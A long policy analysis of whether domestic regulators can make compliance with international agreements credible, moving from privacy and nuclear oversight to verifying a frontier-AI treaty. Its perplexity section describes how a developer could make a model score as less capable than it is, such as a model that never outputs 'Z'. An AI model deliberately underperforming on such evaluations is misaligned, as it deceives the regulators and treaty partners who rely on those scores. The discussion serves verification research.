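In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The case was still open more than a year later, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect how other agencies operate. On 17 November the same court considered Trump's attempt to remove members of two little-known boards, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. LeBlanc's term could expire before the courts decide whether Trump was allowed to remove him.

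### The Latombe judgment

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the 2023 adequacy decision. He sued as an ordinary user of online services and argued that the DPRC depended on the executive. He also objected that American agencies could collect data in bulk without first getting approval from a court or another independent authority.

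Latombe lost on 3 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case*, the judges accepted that the US Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) was independent because the attorney general could dismiss its judges "only for cause", and neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies could improperly influence them. It didn't matter that the executive had created the DPRC. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) explains that the safeguards had to be equivalent to Europe's but could take a different institutional form. The EU court also held that bulk collection needed no prior approval because the DPRC could review it afterwards.

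The judges also treated the privacy board as a safeguard. They reasoned that it functioned independently although it was formally part of the executive, and that the attorney general had to consult it about the DPRC's judges. By the time of the ruling, the appeals court's order had kept the dismissed members off the board for two months.

The judges could overlook this because they ruled on whether protection had been adequate when the Commission adopted its decision in 2023. IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, emphasises this point. EU Law Analysis (2025) objects that the EU's highest court had previously considered the law and facts at the time of the case. Judging a 2023 decision by the facts of 2023 has some logic, but it means a watchdog can pass the test after it has stopped working.

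The General Court left later changes to the Commission, which must keep monitoring the United States and may suspend its decision. But the Commission negotiated the arrangement, and European judges had already annulled two of its earlier decisions on the United States. Suspending the third would disrupt trade and mean admitting that the safeguards it negotiated had failed. The Commission therefore has a conflict of interest too, though a milder one than a government judging its own program.

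Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds. One concerns the rules for appointing and dismissing the DPRC's judges, and another concerns whether an executive order can establish a proper tribunal. The other two concern bulk collection, including the president's power to add new purposes in secret. The notice names the United States as a party, so the American government can defend its watchdog before foreign judges.

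### Europe's response to Slaughter

The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling created another problem by allowing the president to dismiss FTC members at will. The FTC has no role in surveillance, but it enforces the privacy promises that American companies make when they join the data arrangement. The adequacy decision expressly cites the protection from dismissal that the ruling removed.

A month later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, asked the Commission to assess the ruling's effects. Its letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), points out that EU law treats an independent supervisor as a key element of adequate protection. In Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), the legal scholar Max Noll argues that the FTC no longer meets the European standard of independence, even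 if the president never gives it a direct order. He suggests that Trump could restore its independence with an executive order like Biden's, but sees little of the good faith this would require.

It is less certain that the ruling also threatens the DPRC. Christakis and colleagues give three reasons why it doesn't. First, *Slaughter* limits Congress but doesn't bar a president from limiting himself. Second, the DPRC's judges sit on a specialised tribunal, and third, they are probably inferior officers. The ruling didn't remove protection from either group. But the article overstates its case when it claims that eight justices rejected extending *Slaughter* to such officials. The majority postponed the question about tribunals and could still decide it either way.

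Government officials on both sides are confident. At a conference in November 2026, Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and that most complaints would be settled before reaching it. Louisa Klingvall, who handles data flows at the Commission, said it was still assessing the ruling (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). More than 3,700 organisations were using the arrangement at the time. Greenstein's answer shows that the FTC still has its powers, but the European regulators had asked about its independence.

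The adequacy decision remains in force until the Commission repeals it or the EU's highest court annuls it, as Schrems's campaign group, noyb, acknowledges. As of 19 November, Latombe was still waiting for his ruling. Schrems had told reporters in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge based partly on *Slaughter*, but he had not filed it.

If the FTC's loss of independence brings down the decision, many companies could keep sending data under Commission-approved standard contracts. Christakis and colleagues stress that these contracts don't depend on the FTC. noyb replies that companies using them must usually also assess American surveillance, and that those assessments rely on the DPRC and the privacy board. Both sides therefore have reason to regard the surveillance watchdogs as more important than the FTC. After *Schrems II*, Facebook's owner, Meta, continued its transfers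 under such contracts, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion.

The Commission has accepted American assurances three times. The pressure for a better watchdog came instead from a private citizen and from judges the Commission doesn't control. A friendly government that wants a deal may accept a weak watchdog, but EU courts could overrule the Commission if it did. A rival's leaders would probably be much more suspicious at first, but if they also wanted a deal, they might have no independent court to correct them. A rival that trusted a false AI certificate could also risk its security, whereas Europeans risk their privacy if the DPRC fails.

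### Functional independence in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes more limited use of domestic watchdogs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The model for these inspection agreements, INFCIRC/153 (1972), requires each state to keep its own accounts of the material. The IAEA must make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid duplicating its work, but the agency also takes its own measurements.

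Paragraph 81 of the model lists what the IAEA considers when deciding how often and how thoroughly to inspect a facility. One factor is how far the facility's operators are "functionally independent of the State's accounting and control system". If a state laboratory keeps the only accounts of its own plutonium, the IAEA has a reason to inspect it more. Other factors include how promptly the state reports, whether its reports match the inspectors' findings, and how much material it can't account for.

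The model also caps routine inspections. For a plant that processes plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √*E* inspector-days, where *E* is the larger of the amount the plant holds and the amount it handles in a year, in kilograms. The cap can't be lower than 450 days. A plant handling 400 kilograms a year would face at most 30 × 20 = 600 inspector-days. Paragraph 81 helps determine how many of those days the IAEA uses, so a credible domestic system reduces inspections but can't exempt the state from them.

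South Korea shows why this separation matters. In 2004 it disclosed that scientists at a state nuclear research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, some of it to nearly weapons grade, without telling the IAEA. They had also separated a small amount of plutonium in the 1980s. A technical centre that supported the country's nuclear accounting had operated inside the same institute since 1994. The government moved the centre out of the institute in 2004 and replaced it with a separate agency in 2006. An independent centre might not have caught the experiments, but it would have had less reason to protect the scientists.

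Here an international inspectorate judges compliance using its own evidence. If the domestic system is weak, the inspectors can do more of the checking themselves. If they can't verify that material remains in peaceful use, the IAEA's governing board can demand action and report the state to the United Nations Security Council. In the Korean case, the board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Council.

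Paragraph 81 applies only to facilities the IAEA knows about. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, accept inspections only at civilian facilities they choose to offer, and exclude their weapons programs.

### Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety

After Chernobyl, governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on the safety of civil nuclear power plants that took effect in 1996. Article 8 requires each party to have a regulator with enough authority, expertise, money and staff, and to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The US Congress had made roughly the same separation in 1974.

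The parties to the convention judge each other's compliance. Each government writes a report on how it meets its obligations, the others send written questions, and all of them discuss the reports confidentially at a meeting held about every three years. The convention contains no penalties, so a government with a weak regulator risks little more than criticism from other governments. In the United States, the NRC prepares the national report, including the part on its own independence.

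Japan went through several of these reviews while its nuclear regulator was still part of the energy ministry. In 2007 a separate team of foreign regulators, organised by the IAEA, visited Japan and found the regulator effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, though the team suggested making this independence clearer in law. After the Fukushima disaster, an investigation for the Japanese parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

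The foreign reviewers had looked at the same arrangement as the parliament's investigators, but they came at Japan's invitation, relied largely on what officials told them and had no power to compel testimony. The word "effective" in Article 8 also gave Japan room to argue that an office within a ministry could be separate enough. Other countries would now have reason under the article to ask how Trump's order to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission is consistent with the convention, but they could not do much if the answer was unsatisfactory.

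### Grading human rights institutions

Many countries have a national human rights commission or ombudsman that investigates abuses by the government that funds it. The Paris Principles, which the United Nations General Assembly endorsed in 1993, set minimum standards for these bodies, including a broad mandate, a legal basis, adequate funding and secure terms for their members.

A committee of four such institutions, each from a different world region, reviews the others, normally every five years. It recommends an A for full compliance with the principles and a B for partial compliance. Institutions with an A can speak in their own right at the UN Human Rights Council and vote in their global association. A government loses some prestige if its institution is downgraded, but it faces no fine or sanctions.

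The threat of losing an A rating can be enough to change a law. In 2008 the committee warned Malaysia's commission that it would lose its A rating unless its independence improved. Parliament amended the law the next year, lengthening members' terms and creating a committee to advise on appointments, and the commission kept its rating. The reviewers also look at who does a commission's work. They postponed a decision on India's commission in 2023 and again in 2024, partly because it used police officers to investigate complaints, including complaints against the police. In 2025 they recommended a B rating.

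In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram combined statistics with case studies and found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to an institution's effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments and in countries moving towards democracy. The power to handle individual complaints was especially useful because it helped institutions win broad public support, which makes them harder to weaken. Countries did not adopt these safeguards at random, so some of the apparent benefit may come from governments that were already more willing to tolerate criticism.

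An earlier paper by Linos and Pegram, *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), is more directly useful to treaty drafters. They compared 22 safeguards in 107 countries with the wording of the Paris Principles. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firmly worded provisions closely, although the principles are not binding. But authoritarian states ignored the flexibly worded ones or put less effort into them. Negotiators who soften a demand to get an agreement may therefore gain very little from including it.

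The Paris Principles made complaint handling optional, although it turned out to be one of a watchdog's most valuable powers. It may be harder to use in a secret AI project, because few outsiders would know enough to complain. The project's own engineers would be best placed to do so, but they would need protection from the officials who employ them.

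## What an AI agreement would ask a government to prove

A watchdog can certify compliance only with a promise specific enough to check, and no government is known to have made such a promise about limiting frontier AI. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

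Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI an extinction risk, and they accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

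*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier survey from the same institute, covers ways to check a treaty like this. It assumes that governments play a major role in AI development and that the likely violators are well-funded states, so it closely fits a national AI project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines the technical options in more detail, drawing on interviews with 18 experts.

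These works suggest six obligations that a national project might have to meet:

| Obligation | Evidence of compliance | Who holds it | Could a domestic regulator check it? | Could a foreign party check it without the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Operation counts, chip logs, power readings | The project and its data centres | Yes, with its own engineers | At declared sites, if its inspectors have access to the chips |
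| Registration of chips | Sales records, serial numbers, physical counts | Chipmakers and data centres | Yes, except for purchases hidden from it | Partly, by counting declared chips and spying on the rest |
| Notice of large training runs | Training code, data and a compute estimate, filed in advance | The project | Yes, by comparing notices with chip use | Partly, by the same comparison at declared sites |
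| Limits on research | Research plans, code, what staff know | The researchers and their managers | Partly, through interviews and visits | Very little, unless the host state permits interviews |
| Capability tests before internal use | Test results, and proof that the project uses the model it tested | The project | Yes, by running its own tests | Only on secure hardware that both sides trust |
| Security of model weights | Access records, results of staged break-ins | The project's security staff | Yes | Very little, since a close inspection could help a thief |

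### Caps, notices and chip counts

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the cap in the hypothetical case of the oversized run. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that many operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model.

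The draft's definitions would settle part of the argument in the invented case. Training by reward counts as training, so the team could not have left that stage out. A developer also couldn't shrink its total by choosing a convenient number format, because the draft uses whichever of two counting methods gives the higher figure. But the definitions don't mention work that a team repeats after a hardware fault. The draft defines a training run as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The lost work did optimise them until the fault wiped out the result, so a strict reader would count it, but a government whose project was 20% over the cap probably wouldn't.

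Notice of a training run would require the state to describe the run in advance and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, but could not take any data away.

These inspectors would not need a domestic regulator to check a run they knew about. But if a state found that one of its own runs had exceeded a threshold, the draft would require the state to stop and report it. In the invented case, this still depends on the engineer, the director and the minister all passing on the bad news.

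The two leading states would also keep a great deal of control over the checking. They would form an executive council that decides by consensus whether to approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspicious sites. On that wording, a state could veto an inspection of its own hidden data centre. Either state could also block a permanent reduction in a threshold. The head of the technical staff could lower one in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft protects each state's own intelligence gathering, which a veto could not stop.

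The draft would forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs up to 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them perform up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or four years at a more realistic half speed. But they could reach 10²², the level that requires notice, in one or two weeks. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban much more than it helps enforce the duty to give notice.

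Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" for monitored sites. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator must then show that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation.

Suppose, as in the invented case, that a site has 100,000 H100s and the cap is 10²⁷ operations. At full speed the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If inspectors verify 70% of that capacity, roughly 0.9 × 10²⁷ remains, too little for a separate secret run above the cap. But the project could declare a run of 0.9 × 10²⁷ and secretly use some of the remaining capacity to extend it past the cap. The inspectors would therefore also have to confirm that the declared run produced the final model, for example by repeating parts of it on other computers. Those computers must not leak the project's code to the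 rival or let the project fake the result. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, a verifier has to confirm that the project trained its models as it described and that the models have the properties it claims. For undeclared work, the verifier has to account for all the chips in known data centres and rule out hidden ones.

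One proposal has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if states developed it fully. One layer uses security features inside AI chips to log what each chip does. A second uses network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. A third uses sensors such as power meters to show how much computing a site did, and trusted computers to repeat samples of it. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

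Features inside the chips could give the most exact results, but they have unsolved technical problems, and a state may distrust chips from its rival's suppliers. States could fit some taps and sensors to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around all three technical layers until researchers do much more work on them. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, and governments have used similar methods before. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

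Much of the difficult verification technology protects one state's secrets from another. A domestic regulator with security clearances could do without most of it by reading the logs and questioning the engineers directly, so it could check declared work sooner and more cheaply than a foreign inspectorate. But it would be much worse at finding undeclared work, because its own government would be hiding the site from it. A foreign intelligence agency might well find that site first, since spying is the only layer of verification that can work without the host state's permission.

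Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, and a hidden site may be hard to recognise, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Chip sales records can also help a government prove its honesty, because the seller keeps them where the project can't edit them, and a foreign seller may be willing to show them to others.

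### Research, capability tests and model weights

A cap on computation would limit AI capability less and less if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap would, after three years, produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the cap was set. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which they admit is "normally a bad idea".

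This would be the hardest promise to prove. A new method can be a few pages of mathematics, and a researcher can test it on a small computer. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and spying, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. An unfamiliar technique in the code of an approved run would also be evidence of forbidden research. But a national project could keep its discovery out of such runs and save it until the treaty ends.

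Capability tests need to come before internal use because a project can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it, and a national project might never release it. A foreign tester also has to know that the model on the test machine is the one the project uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a state, and that the science of testing models is still young. A domestic regulator could demand the model and run its own tests, but it would also have to rely on immature testing methods.

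Model weights are a model's stored parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. The treaty partner is one of the parties most likely to steal them, so a government would have good reason not to show the partner's inspectors its defences in detail. A domestic regulator is much better suited to checking those defences. It would also meet less resistance, because the project already wants to keep its weights from rivals.

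### The dispute over perplexity

Computation is only a proxy for capability, which is what governments fear. OpenAI proposed a more direct measure in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for shared safety standards based partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they backed perplexity as the measure but did not propose a first limit, a penalty or anyone to check compliance.

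Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *pᵢ*, its loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always hesitated between two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2, so a lower score is better.

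GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and the company's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss reached about 0.76 (a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI keeps this code out of training so that a model can't memorise the answers. Testing on private code is sensible scientific practice, but it means that nobody else can repeat the test.

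Two developers' scores are hard to compare even if both report them honestly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score depends on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models' log probabilities for a test passage both add up to −800. The model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.80, while the one that divides it into 800 longer tokens has a loss of 1.00, although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring the loss per character would remove this particular difference.

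Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published his own company's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by reward. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

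Kaplan also argued that a developer could shift its score by changing the training recipe or the format of the test. He thought a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

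The possibility of gaming matters most for a treaty, because a developer close to a cap wants its model to look worse, whereas developers normally want their models to look good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to the correct token whenever a Z comes next, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite. Any auditor would notice this trick, but a developer could use subtler ones.

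To catch cheating, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Even then, they might not agree on what counts as cheating. A developer could have good scientific reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and that could also lower the model's score.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they think such a party could easily build a shared test. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and improve the rules over time. That seems plausible for companies under one government. Between rival states, the auditor would need to see each side's most valuable code, because outsiders can partly check an operation count with a power meter but can't check perplexity that way. A government that owned the developer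 would also be interpreting the rule for its own project. The Reagan administration used one ambiguous statement attached to a treaty to argue that the treaty allowed a space weapon, and the definition of an honest perplexity score would be much more open to interpretation than that statement.

### The case for a single project

Under the draft treaty, each government would have to keep to the training limits and enforce them on everyone in its territory. The United States would have to enforce them on several powerful companies, each with its own data centres, lawyers and lobbyists. If it merged the companies into one national project, the president could stop every large training run with a single order. Foreign inspectors would have fewer sites to visit and one set of records to examine. The government also couldn't blame a violation on a company acting without its knowledge.

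A merger would also remove some of the pressure to cheat. OpenAI wants shared rules partly because a cautious company can otherwise fall behind its competitors, and a single merged project would have no domestic competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not protect their models from foreign spies and that the government would have to take charge. A project with military-grade security could more easily keep a promise to protect its weights.

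In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson lean against merging the Western projects, mainly because a merger would concentrate power in too few hands. They agree that it would end the race between those projects, but find its effects on security and on the race with China unclear. The independent centres of power they want to keep are also independent sources of evidence about treaty compliance, though their article is not about verification.

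### Losing the rivals and witnesses

A merger would put regulator and developer under the same leader and leave the country without competing companies that watch each other. A competitor hires people who have worked elsewhere in the industry, bids for the same chips and can tell when another company's results look too good for its declared computing power. It has the expertise to understand a violation and a commercial reason to report it.

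The perplexity dispute shows how useful this can be. Pachocki published figures that OpenAI had kept private for years, and within two weeks Kaplan, a rival's chief scientist, published his own and explained the measure's weaknesses. Each company had an interest in the outcome, and nobody outside had checked either set of figures, but the public learned much more from the two sets together than either company had disclosed before. In a single national project, Pachocki and Kaplan would have been colleagues, and their disagreement might have stayed secret.

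Employees would also be in a weaker position to object. An engineer who objects to a company's conduct can leave for a competitor, but a national project would be the only employer in the country for this kind of work. Secrecy laws could make it a crime to speak to outsiders. The treaty could require a protected channel for whistleblowers, but officials of the same government would probably run it. AI systems are also doing more of the work of building AI, and the more of a training run they carry out, the fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

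Competition is only a partial safeguard. Companies may all prefer a loose reading of the rules and keep quiet about each other's violations. A government with a thriving private industry could also run a secret project without the companies ever learning of it.

A single government project would make chips easier to count and a training cap easier to check, because that evidence is physical and would be in fewer places. But it would make research limits and capability tests harder to check, because outsiders would depend more on people who all work for the same employer.

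A state could also get much of the benefit of fewer sites without merging its companies. Scher and colleagues propose gathering AI chips into monitored facilities, and competing companies could rent computing time in the same ones. Inspectors would have as few buildings to visit as under a national project, but each company would still have its own engineers and records. Each would also still have a reason to complain if another customer seemed to be using more chips than it had declared.

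## Whether a domestic regulator can convince a rival state

A certificate of compliance is good evidence only if a state that broke the agreement would have had trouble getting one. If an American regulator certified that a national AI project had stayed under a training cap, Chinese officials would ask how likely the regulator was to certify a project that had exceeded the cap. American officials would ask the same about a Chinese certificate.

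### What a certificate is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, gives the rival's belief that the state is complying once it has seen a certificate:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Here *p* is the rival's belief before the certificate, *a* is the chance that the certifier approves a compliant program, and *b* is the chance that it approves a violating one.

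The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI program. Suppose the rival is at first 60% confident that the program is compliant, so *p* = 0.6. A government that certifies itself always approves a compliant program (*a* = 1) and approves a violating one 95% of the time (*b* = 0.95), because it occasionally admits a violation. Its certificate raises the rival's confidence to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95), or 61%. A regulator that the rival trusts might approve 95% of compliant programs and 30% of violating ones. Its certificate raises the rival's confidence to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.12), or 83%.

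| Who certifies | *a* | *b* | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government itself | 1 | 0.95 | 61% |
| A regulator the rival trusts | 0.95 | 0.3 | 83% |
| A regulator that the government has an even chance of controlling | 0.975 | 0.625 | 70% |
| A trusted regulator that sees only declared sites | 0.95 | 0.625 | 70% |
| A regulator with both of these problems | 0.975 | 0.79 | 65% |

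A regulator under the government's control would behave like the government, so the third row averages the two above it. The fourth row assumes that half of all violations happen at hidden sites, where they pass 95% of the time. The two problems do about the same damage but need different remedies, because better protection from dismissal would not help a regulator find a data centre that its government had hidden. When both problems occur, the certificate is worth only four percentage points more than the government's own word.

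Whether even 83% confidence is enough depends on how much the rival would lose if it complied while the other side cheated. If that loss would be four times what the rival gains from mutual restraint, it should stay in the agreement only when it is more than 80% confident. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the threshold rises to 90%, and a trusted regulator would have to miss fewer than about 16% of violations to meet it. The result also depends on the rival's initial confidence. A rival that started at 20% would reach only 44% after a certificate from the trusted regulator.

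A refusal would change the rival's mind much more than a certificate would. If the trusted regulator declined to certify the program, the rival's belief that the program complies would fall from 60% to about 10%. A government therefore has a strong reason to keep a refusal secret, and a regulator that can't publish refusals adds little to self-certification.

The formula leaves out one possible benefit. A regulator may deter violations, which would raise *p* before anyone issued a certificate.

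### Making a breach costly at home

The case for a domestic regulator depends on three claims: it increases the domestic consequences of breaking the agreement, it means more people would have to keep a violation secret, and it gives foreign inspectors audited records to work from.

The first claim comes from the theory of credible commitment. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs, another way to convince a foreign government. Tying hands exposes a leader to later penalties, usually at home, for going back on a promise or threat, while sinking costs means bearing them at the start, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never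 bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the same distinction to these institutions, which may commit a state to a course of action or only signal what it wants.

An AI inspectorate is a weak signal if its only cost is money, because its budget would be tiny compared with the cost of frontier AI, and a government that planned to cheat could easily afford it. Giving the inspectorate the power to publish violations is a stronger signal, since publication could ruin a cheating government but poses little risk to a compliant one. A government that grants this power may be revealing that it already intended to comply. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, describes a similar argument that international institutions mainly screen out the states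 least likely to keep the rules. An institution that mainly screens states would do little to change their behaviour, but a rival could still learn something from a state's decision to join.

The statistical evidence on tying hands comes mostly from military disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* estimates that between 1993 and 2007, higher domestic penalties for backing down made countries more likely to stand firm in 78% of pairs of states, counting each direction separately, but also more likely to start disputes in 81%. These are model estimates for public confrontations. Voters can see whether their leader backed down in a public confrontation, but they would learn about a secret training run only if somebody told them.

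Xinyuan Dai's work explains why a regulator might help convince a rival state. In *Compliance mechanisms*, Dai (2009) observed that states often fail to punish each other even when an international institution reports a violation, and looked for domestic pressure to comply. In the model in *Why Comply?* (Dai 2005), that pressure depends on how much electoral leverage domestic groups have and how well informed they are. A regulator that publishes its findings would inform the groups that want the agreement kept.

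However, other groups would want the treaty broken. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, modelled competing groups and found that democratic institutions help compliance only under some conditions. Duck of Minerva discusses a related point by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin, that an agreement also mobilises the people who stand to lose from compliance. With a national AI project, these could include its contractors, the towns that host its data centres and voters who fear a Chinese lead. Some of them might welcome news that the project had exceeded its cap.

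The deterrent would also be weakest when the rival most needed it. Suppose a leader would lose 10 units of political support if a breach were exposed, and the regulator creates a 50% chance of exposure. The expected loss is 5 units, enough to deter a breach worth 4. If intelligence reports then suggest that the rival is close to a breakthrough, the same breach may look worth 8, and the regulator no longer deters it. Voters may also forgive a breach more readily in a crisis, so the leader could lose less support from exposure when a breach is more tempting.

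A government can also free itself from oversight in advance by dismissing the regulator or changing the law. This would be less dangerous if the rival could see it happen and suspend its own limits in response, as the EU can suspend data transfers. But the rival might have only a few months to react before the government finished a large training run.

### Making secrets harder to keep

Inspectors add to the number of people who could reveal a violation. If each of *n* people who know a secret has a chance *q* of revealing it within a year, and they act independently, the probability that it stays secret for the year is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 50 project staff and a 1% chance for each, the probability of a leak is about 39%. Adding 20 inspectors with the same 1% chance would raise it to 51%. If each inspector instead had a 5% chance, perhaps because the law protected them, it would rise to 78%.

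People in a secret program don't act independently, though. They work under the same secrecy laws, share many loyalties and notice what happens to the first colleague who speaks up. In a crisis, most of them may see silence as patriotic. The government also decides whom to tell, and if it planned a breach, it wouldn't tell the inspectors. The CIA began its replica germ bomb project before the White House knew about it.

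This claim is therefore stronger for violations that begin as mistakes. In the invented case of the oversized training run, the engineers exceeded the cap before anyone decided to hide it, and on-site inspectors might have seen the restarts as they happened. Inspectors would be much less likely to hear about a second data centre that the leadership built to cheat.

A foreign rival would have trouble interpreting the inspectors' silence, because they would be equally quiet whether they had nothing to report or were too frightened to report a great deal. Regular public reports reduce this problem, since outsiders notice when the reports stop, as happened in July 2026 with the safety board for American nuclear weapons plants. A missed report could make a rival more suspicious, though the delay could also have a harmless explanation.

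### Giving foreign inspectors something to check

Accepting the third claim requires less trust in the regulator, because foreign inspectors can test the regulator's work. Nuclear safeguards already combine national accounting of nuclear material with international inspection, although some national systems are much more effective than others, according to an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

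Suppose a regulator hands over 1,000 records of chip use, 50 of which are false. Inspectors who choose 60 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works even if the regulator is dishonest, as long as the inspectors choose the sample themselves and can check the records another way, such as with power meters that both sides trust. An honest regulator makes the work cheaper and faster, since it will already have corrected many mistakes and can explain odd-looking records.

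Foreign peer reviews could show a rival more of how the regulator works. The IAEA has offered such reviews of national nuclear accounting since 2004, at the state's request, using its own staff and outside experts (IAEA, 2021). The reviews cover the system's performance as well as its rules. But invited reviewers can miss a great deal, as those who reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima did.

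Sampling and peer review don't cover sites that have no records, but foreign intelligence might help there. If intelligence could be expected to detect half of the violations at hidden sites that the regulator misses, and it had found nothing, the trusted regulator's certificate in the fourth row of the table would raise the rival's belief in compliance to 79% instead of 70%.

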